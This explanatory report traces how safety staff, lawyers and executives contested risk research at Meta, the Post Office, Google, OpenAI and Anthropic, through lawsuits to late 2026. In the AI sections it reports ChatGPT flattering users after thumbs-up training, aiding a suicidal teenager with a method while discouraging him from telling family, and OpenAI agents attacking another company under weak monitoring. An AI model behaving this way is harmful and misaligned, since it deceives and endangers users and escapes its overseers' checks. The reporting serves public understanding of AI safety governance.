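Mark Zuckerberg saw the danger of doing research soon after Frances Haugen's leak reached the press, and on September 15, 2021, he emailed senior colleagues to ask whether Meta should change how it studied social harms. The Verge described the email in an article that Digitpatrox reprinted as *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple did not seem to study such harms and that its approach had "worked surprisingly well for them". The subject line included "privileged and confidential", but New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email.

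Other executives wanted to keep doing research. Javier Olivan called it "the responsible thing to do", though he suggested limiting it to harms with a clear link to Meta's products. They even discussed disbanding the teams that studied sensitive subjects, but chose to centralise them instead. In October Zuckerberg wrote publicly that attacking companies for studying their effects would teach them that "it's safer not to look at all", according to GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*. He promised Meta would continue its research.

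About six weeks later, Meta's lawyers gave a presentation to researchers at Reality Labs, the company's virtual reality division. The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025) describes the slides, which current and former employees had given to Congress. The lawyers suggested doing highly sensitive research under attorney-client privilege, with researchers copying lawyers on their emails, having lawyers review all findings and sharing the results only with people who needed them. The lawyers also advised researchers to avoid writing that anything was "illegal" or "not compliant".

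Children's use of the headsets was especially sensitive because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, an American law that restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The law generally applies to a service for older users only if the company has *actual knowledge* that a particular user is a child. In January 2022 an official told staff not to write "kids" as if they were sure, and proposed "alleged minors with young sounding voices who may be underage". In 2023 a lawyer advised a researcher to avoid collecting data that showed children using the headsets, "due to regulatory concerns". Savage told a Senate committee in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that if Meta had acknowledged underage users, it would have had to remove them, which would have reduced the user numbers it reported to shareholders.

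Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, said Meta did not allow a study of what percentage of children were harmed there. Jason Sattizahn, another former researcher, described a survey in which 44 percent of headset users reported harm in the previous three weeks. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also said a boss had ordered the deletion of a German teenager's statement that adults had propositioned his brother, who was under 10.

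Meta denied suppressing research. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the whistleblowers had combined a few examples into a false narrative and that Meta had never had a blanket ban on studying children under 13. Meta did not confirm or dispute the German deletion, but said privacy law requires companies to delete data about young children collected without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that the mother had consented. Meta also said its lawyers advise on studies, but research leaders decide which ones to do.

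Lever said Meta had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues since early 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which makes a complete shutdown of this research implausible. But the whistleblowers complained about questions researchers could not ask, and the total does not show what those questions were. It also does not show whether Meta did less research after the leak, because Lever gave no comparable figure for earlier years.

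A youth researcher told the Post that a lawyer had rejected a proposal to assess harms to children. The researcher then worked with product operations staff, who faced fewer restrictions, to collect hundreds of allegations of grooming, bullying and other abuse from public app reviews and Facebook groups. They compiled these in a 59-page document but shared it with only a few colleagues.

Outside pressure achieved more. In March 2022 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about Meta's compliance with the children's privacy law, and within months the company began to develop accounts with parental controls for children aged 10 to 12. Fear of liability, which had discouraged staff from counting the children, helped get them some protection once a regulator asked about them.

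### What a company's lawyers may tell its researchers

Courts have disagreed about whether Meta's lawyers went too far in advising researchers on a separate set of studies of teenagers. The dispute concerns four documents in which researchers discussed the lawyers' advice. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over young users' mental health.

In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not keep certain internal documents confidential. She wrote in the *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research. In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice to take out parts that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators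 could use those parts. Another document concerned efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

Williams relied on an exception that removes privilege from legal advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only *probable cause*, a reasonable basis to believe that Meta had acted on such advice, and did not decide whether it had. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

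Two California courts read the same documents in January 2026 and let Meta keep the advice confidential. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that the federal court's reasoning depended on Meta having kept the earlier versions of the research. The court ordered Meta to hand over those versions so the plaintiffs could see what had changed. The state court in Los Angeles held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July, the District of Columbia's highest court refused to overturn Williams's ruling, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

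The best argument for Meta is that companies need candid legal advice to obey the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) points out that lawyers routinely correct language that presents one employee's guess as the company's conclusion. An engineer who writes "this is negligence" may be wrong about the law. If courts made companies disclose all such advice, companies might stop consulting lawyers about safety research, or stop doing the research.

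A lawyer can make a report more accurate by correcting a false statement, but removing a true finding makes it less useful to the people who could act on it. The California rulings protect the outside parties in a lawsuit, who can get the old drafts, but do less for an executive who saw only the final version. None of the rulings requires a company to do a study that its lawyers would rather avoid.

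### The Post Office's missing minutes

Britain's state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers for theft or false accounting, relying on its Horizon accounting software, which had bugs that could make money appear to be missing. Post Office staff had learned damaging facts, but some of its lawyers failed to pass them on.

English prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help the defence. The public inquiry heard that an in-house lawyer was sent a report on a Horizon bug three days before the trial of Seema Misra, a branch manager, in October 2010. Misra's defence did not receive it, and she went to prison while pregnant. The lawyer denied a cover-up.

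In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at an outside firm, advised the Post Office that its expert witness had known about bugs and had not told the courts. The Post Office began weekly calls to gather reports of problems with Horizon. The next month, Clarke wrote that someone had reportedly ordered minutes of these calls to be shredded, on the theory that "if it's not minuted it's not in the public domain". He warned that the Post Office had a duty to record and keep this information.

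Until late 2020, the Post Office did not disclose Clarke's July advice to the people it had prosecuted. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. A duty to disclose had existed throughout, but it depended on the Post Office and its lawyers reporting evidence against their own side.

### Rules that punish ignorance

The law can discourage companies from staying ignorant by holding them responsible for what they should have known. US road safety law requires a carmaker to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. In a 1983 case against GM, a federal court held that a carmaker cannot escape its duties by declining to make that determination. GM's staff still avoided the word "stall", and the rule may have had little effect because detection was uncertain and the maximum fine was small.

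Proving what a company should have known is also hard if nobody has done the research. The law professor Wendy Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that chemical makers benefit from leaving their products untested, because victims usually have to prove that a product caused their illness. In the medicine app example, a "should have known" rule might raise q from 5 to 20 percent when there is no study. Releasing the app without a study would then cost $50 million, still much less than studying and waiting.

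*Strict liability*, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, is closer to the table's second rule. It gives the safety group an argument for doing a study before anyone knows what the results will be. But proof that the company knew of the danger can still lead to punitive damages, so lawyers have some reason to worry about a damaging memo.

A duty to report risks can discourage companies from researching them if the research is voluntary. In the economic model in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), companies investigate less when they must disclose bad results. If they are strictly liable for the harm, however, the disclosure rule makes no difference.

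Required testing avoids this problem. An American drug company must test a new drug and give the results to the Food and Drug Administration before selling it, so its safety staff do not have to persuade anyone to allow the trials. Since 2003, carmakers have also had to report claims of deaths and injuries to NHTSA, even if they have not determined whether a defect caused them. Delaware's duty of oversight gives directors a related reason not to stay ignorant.

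The cases at GM, Meta and the Post Office came to light through deaths, leaks and court proceedings, so they cannot show how often companies avoid learning about risks. A better test would compare how much safety research similar companies do before and after one of them loses a major lawsuit. Researchers would need records of rejected proposals as well as finished studies, but a company that fears legal discovery has good reason not to keep such records.

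## 2020 to 2026: disputes over chatbots and the first wave of lawsuits

Google had a chatbot it could have released well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its executives repeatedly refused to release it. For about two years, the cautious side won one of the industry's most commercially important disputes. ChatGPT's success then led Google to abandon that caution within months. Lawsuits over chatbots began in earnest only later, so many of these disputes happened before anyone knew whether a court would hold a company responsible for what its chatbot told people.

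### Google withholds its chatbot

Google's chatbot LaMDA, first called Meena, began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at the company. His team wanted to release at least a limited version. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders rejected the proposal because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness (reprinted by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*). Google had published those principles after the protest over Project Maven.

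De Freitas kept trying to get the chatbot released, together with Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind modern language models. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, add the chatbot to Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and offer a public demonstration. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates or a psychologist.

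It is hard to tell how much of this win was due to Google's ethics staff. Executives also feared for the company's reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay within a day in 2016 after users prompted it to praise Hitler. Google employees also understood that giving a chatbot's own answers, instead of linking to other people's pages, could increase the company's liability if those answers were harmful or plagiarized, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team, said of the ethics staff, "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." She thought the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

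ChatGPT attracted more than a million users in five days, which gave Google a business reason to move faster. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. In March 2023 it launched Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) reports that shortly before the launch, one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its scuba diving advice could lead to serious injury or death. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, reportedly overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard unready, though she said the decision was not hers alone. According to 9to5Google's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, managers told ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI tools. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams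 that apply its AI principles.

Google's principles had not changed, and the law on harmful answers was much the same as a year earlier. If either had been the main restraint, it should have kept holding Google back. But waiting now meant losing users to OpenAI and Microsoft, which raised C, the cost of caution. Gebru's explanation therefore fits best, although Google also said that it had improved the chatbot's safety and accuracy over the years.

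Google's refusal also protected the public less than it seemed to, because the engineers who disagreed with it, Shazeer and De Freitas, could build a similar product elsewhere. Google rehired them in August 2024, as Tubefilter reported. That October, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI and Google over his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google, so Google had to defend itself over a kind of product it had once refused to release. The case was in settlement talks by April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

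### An early dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff argued about emotional dependence on chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the dispute in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In 2020 OpenAI let an app called Replika use its language model to power artificial companions, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others thought letting Replika use the model was too risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

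OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Ethical argument is a more likely cause than liability, because lawsuits over chatbots' emotional effects were then almost unheard of. But OpenAI also had little to lose from the ban, since it did not yet have a mass-market chatbot. By October 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with it.

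### One week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o was the first major test of OpenAI's procedure for checking whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. No law required the procedure, and OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House that it would test its models rigorously was voluntary.

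Testers completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the team in charge of the tests said a week was enough but acknowledged that the schedule had been "squeezed". OpenAI said it had not cut corners and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

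The testing team had also secured a fallback plan in April, when its representative warned company leaders that time would be short. The leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This made caution easier, because OpenAI could have withheld the riskier version without delaying the launch. The tests did not trigger the plan, so nobody learned whether the leaders would have kept their word.

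### The update that testers thought felt "off"

In April 2025 OpenAI had several new versions of GPT-4o to choose from, and it tested the best ones on a small share of users. These users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with people to win their approval. OpenAI's account differs somewhat. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledges that some expert testers had doubts but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

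Either way, OpenAI overruled the testers and launched HH on April 25 because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Much like the risk staff at Goethebank, the testers relied on judgment and had no authoritative number to support it, while the product team could show exactly how many people came back. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

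User approval had also misled OpenAI in training, because the company had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. The comparison among users then favored the version this reward had helped produce, so it was not an independent check.

The testers had failed to stop the update, but public ridicule led OpenAI to begin withdrawing it within days, on April 28. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, for example, ChatGPT had answered that the idea "has potential". Liability had little visible effect on the decision, since nobody had yet sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's flattery.

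OpenAI retreated only partway, to a version from late March that Altman also described as too sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It promised to let problems with a model's behavior block future launches, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and users liked the model. This gave testers a stronger formal position than they had in April, though only OpenAI's leaders could enforce the promise.

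### Adam Raine and the safeguards of 2025

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Adam had talked with ChatGPT about suicide for weeks. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and in the final messages it helped him with a method. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It told the court that he had misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

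His parents allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests in 2024 to launch ahead of Google. Staff complaints about the testing schedule therefore became useful to plaintiffs a year later. But the tests OpenAI squeezed into a week were mainly for catastrophic misuse, so a longer schedule might not have revealed how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager. The withdrawn update can't explain his death either, because he died on April 11, two weeks before it launched.

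OpenAI introduced many safeguards for teenagers and people in distress that year, and the order of events helps show which ones the lawsuits could have caused.

| Date | Outside pressure | OpenAI's response or change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Users email Altman about strange, intense conversations | Leaders ask staff to investigate |
| Early August | News reports of delusions and breakdowns | Reminders to take breaks; GPT-5, which challenges delusions more |
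| August 25 and 26 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children; Raine's parents sue | Says safeguards can weaken in long conversations and plans parental controls |
| September | Attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI; Federal Trade Commission demands information from chatbot companies | Parental controls, with alerts about possible self-harm |
| October | Some users complain that GPT-5 is cold | Better detection of distress; Altman plans looser rules for adults |
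| November | Seven more suits in California | Age checks still in preparation |
| January 2026 | Suits and state inquiries continue | Software that estimates users' ages |

The Raine suit cannot have caused the break reminders or GPT-5, which both came before it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had described his team's work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June, and the company's leaders had known about the problem since March. The suit is more likely to have influenced the parental controls, because OpenAI announced its plans for them on the day the parents sued and introduced them about a month later. The suit may have sped up that work, but so may the attorneys general. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also object to OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a for-profit company, so OpenAI had a reason to satisfy them that was unrelated to damages.

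The idea of break reminders at OpenAI dates back to a study by its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. People who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't prove that heavy use caused them. The researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks, but they were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. Nothing came of the idea for months, until OpenAI heard how severely some users had suffered, according to an excerpt published by the MIT Media Lab. The researchers seem to have limited their own request, like the AI ethics staff who expected a refusal.

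But in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

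### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the account. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police, because it concluded that the conversations did not show the "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" that its rule required.

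Police say that on February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI then discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban.

Accounts of who made the June decision conflict. The Decoder attributes it to management. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing the same Wall Street Journal report in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, says the dozen employees themselves decided against a referral after a debate. In the first account, executives overruled some of their risk staff, while in the second, the staff disagreed among themselves and those who favored a referral lost.

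In April 2026 seven families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that a safety team urged management to notify the police and that management refused. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the safety team's recommendation. One complaint alleges that the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it.

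Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, notes that this complaint makes the accusation "on information and belief". Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove directly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that political or public relations concerns played any part. Discovery could settle the question by giving the victims' lawyers the messages from June 2025.

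Kwon told Bond that both the investigators and the legal department report to him. So even if OpenAI's account is right, the investigators had no independent route to the police, because they worked under the same executive as the lawyers responsible for protecting the company.

### What changed the rule on calling the police

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for AI on February 26, two days after ministers met with the company. According to the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts "several months ago" with help from experts on mental health, behavior and law enforcement. A user no longer had to mention a target, a weapon and a time for OpenAI to consider the danger imminent. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

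If this is accurate, neither the shooting nor the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits of April and September can have caused the new criteria. The Raine suit and the seven suits of November 2025 could have contributed, since OpenAI may have revised its rule while defending them. The staff who had wanted to report the account may also have persuaded their colleagues once the dispute was over. But O'Leary was writing to a government that was deciding whether to regulate OpenAI, and so had a reason to show that the company had improved before anyone forced it to.

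The effect of political pressure is clearer in the rest of the letter. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, had told OpenAI that the government would make changes itself if the company did not act "very quickly". Two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The ministers got these promises without passing a law or filing a suit.

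Altman apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" and wanted one national rule for when an AI company must report a user.

### How privacy law can discourage a warning

Wells described a wider dispute at OpenAI in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*. The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, and some staff wanted to refer more. At a meeting about this, the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy, according to *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of the report by Inshorts. The argument was about how often to call the police in general, so it is not evidence that lawyers blocked a call about Van Rootselaar.

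Lawyers who cared only about OpenAI's liability could have taken that position. A company risks a privacy claim from a user if it reports them, and a claim from the victims if it stays silent and the user attacks somebody. Suppose a safety team wants to report 3,000 users a year instead of 30. If each extra report has a 1 percent chance of leading to a privacy claim that costs $500,000, the extra reports would cost about $15 million a year. Suppose they would also prevent one attack every two years, and that each attack would cost the company $300 million if it were held liable. The amount the company saves by preventing attacks then depends on q, the chance of being held liable for staying silent.

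| Chance of being held liable for an attack (q) | Yearly savings from preventing attacks | Yearly cost of privacy claims | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.5 million | $15 million | Report few users |
| 40% | $60 million | $15 million | Report many users |

In June 2025, q probably looked low. Courts have sometimes required professionals to protect people from someone dangerous, and in 1976 California's Supreme Court applied such a duty to therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim. But OpenAI had only a stranger's messages, unlike a therapist, who knows the patient. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court had applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company.

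The privacy risk was more familiar. OpenAI has told users that it plans to send only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. The Federal Trade Commission could punish it for breaking that promise. In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of letting "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In another privacy case, OpenAI argued that users had agreed to terms allowing it to disclose their prompts to third parties, MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports. If courts accept that defense, reporting a dangerous user will carry less legal risk, and the safety team will find it easier to argue for doing so.

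There is also an ethical argument for privacy. Many people tell ChatGPT about violent thoughts they will never act on, or ask for help with a crime novel, and a mistaken report could send armed police to their homes. Both sides of the dispute at OpenAI could therefore appeal to ethics as well as to the law.

The Tumbler Ridge suits may also encourage AI companies to avoid learning about threats, because the victims' strongest evidence is that OpenAI's systems and staff noticed the account. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants a law that requires AI companies to report violent threats. Such a law would also have to require companies to search for threats, or they would still have an advantage in not looking. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that either lawsuits or strict regulation would prevent such attacks, because the causes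 of an atrocity are often unclear. He also worries that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

### Where the cases stood in December 2026

In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether OpenAI is legally responsible for these harms. OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Moving the suits there could save OpenAI money even if it lost, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

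British Columbia and the local school board nevertheless chose California when they sued OpenAI and Altman on September 21. The province asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is difficult to prove, because the police might have visited Van Rootselaar in June 2025 and found no grounds to act. The lawsuit gives the province a way to demand the shooter's chat history, which its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

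In a separate case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the same shooting.

Most of the suits over suicide and delusions are in California's state courts, where a San Francisco judge is handling many of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expected them to be added. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described families who did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

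State governments have taken a different legal route. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn of its dangers. Fortune (2026) reported that several states investigating user safety also subpoenaed OpenAI that month, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own courts. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled with the states in August.

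*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling harmful products safe. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that OpenAI should have known of the dangers.

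State deception claims may be easier to prove than the families' claims. The parents of a teenager who died have to convince a jury that ChatGPT helped cause the death, but a state that alleges deception can focus on what OpenAI promised and what it knew. The penalties can also grow with the number of violations, as Meta's did in New Mexico. A safety team at OpenAI could use that threat to insist that the company keep its public promises, though executives could also respond by promising less.

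## 2023 to 2026: safety teams for catastrophic risk at frontier labs

Some safety staff at the leading AI laboratories work on disasters that have never happened, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, or escaping its developers' control and attacking computers around the world. The OpenAI staff who argued about suicidal teenagers and violent users could point to people who might already be in danger. Until the summer of 2026, the teams working on catastrophic risk had no victims to point to and little law to cite, so they relied mainly on their employers' promises.

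Many of those promises are in *frontier safety frameworks*, published rules that tie dangerous abilities in a model to safeguards the company must add. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, originally proposed such policies. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve.

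Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and to protect a Critical model even during development. If a safety team finds that a new model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, the team has to persuade others only that the model has reached the High level, not that releasing it would be wrong or that victims would sue. Executives can still dispute the test or argue that the safeguards are good enough.

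According to METR, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Many of these conditions are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They found that companies generally do not specify how capable a model must be for them to pause its development.

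### Who may stop a release

At OpenAI, safety staff can recommend delaying a model, but executives decide. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage from the first version, released in December 2023, that also made leadership the decision-maker. Florida alleges that Sam Altman used this power to overrule staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

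OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, which the company confirmed in October 2025 when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. Before relying on this power, Rosenbacke and colleagues would want evidence that somebody had used or tested it.

Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with far more influence than an ordinary compliance chief but less independence from the business. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned decisions to "appropriate" governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, without naming one person to make the final decision. None of the three laboratories gave the staff who ran the tests a veto.

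The companies can also change the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised that its own safeguards would stay more protective than the rival's. A product manager who wants to launch can therefore cite such a release as a reason to revise the rule the safety team is relying on.

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. This separation may make it harder for a regulator to punish OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

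### Superalignment's missing compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team needed this computing power for experiments, but OpenAI also needed computing power to train new models and run ChatGPT.

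Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given its Superalignment team the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Outside pressure to keep the promise was weak. Politicians had become interested in AI risk, and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in the month it announced the team. But nobody outside the company could check how many chips the team received, and no customer had a legal claim to them. Internal politics probably hurt the team too. In November 2023 Sutskever joined other directors in removing Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. After that, Sutskever was much less able to win support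 for an expensive request.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate for a more powerful model. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do, and requires regular public reports on risk. Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

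A serious argument for this change is that if the most careful laboratory stops and the others continue, the less careful ones will build the most powerful models and the world may be no safer. The argument against it is that safety staff most need a commitment when the company has a strong reason to break it, and a commitment that lapses whenever rivals are moving fast gives them nothing to cite at those times.

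The revision was not clearly a defeat for a risk team, because Anthropic's leaders have long argued for AI safety themselves and presented the change as their own judgment. Outside pressure mostly favored the revision. Competition had grown, and California's law requires a company that changes its framework to publish a justification, but not to keep the old commitments. Anthropic published the revision on February 24, the day the Pentagon gave it three days to drop its two limits on military use. Anthropic kept those limits at great expense, so its leaders had not simply become unwilling to accept losses for the sake of caution.

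### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company, two employees emailed top executives to say that the newest models were not being monitored appropriately during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and described them in an article that Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. The employees said no new security protocols followed.

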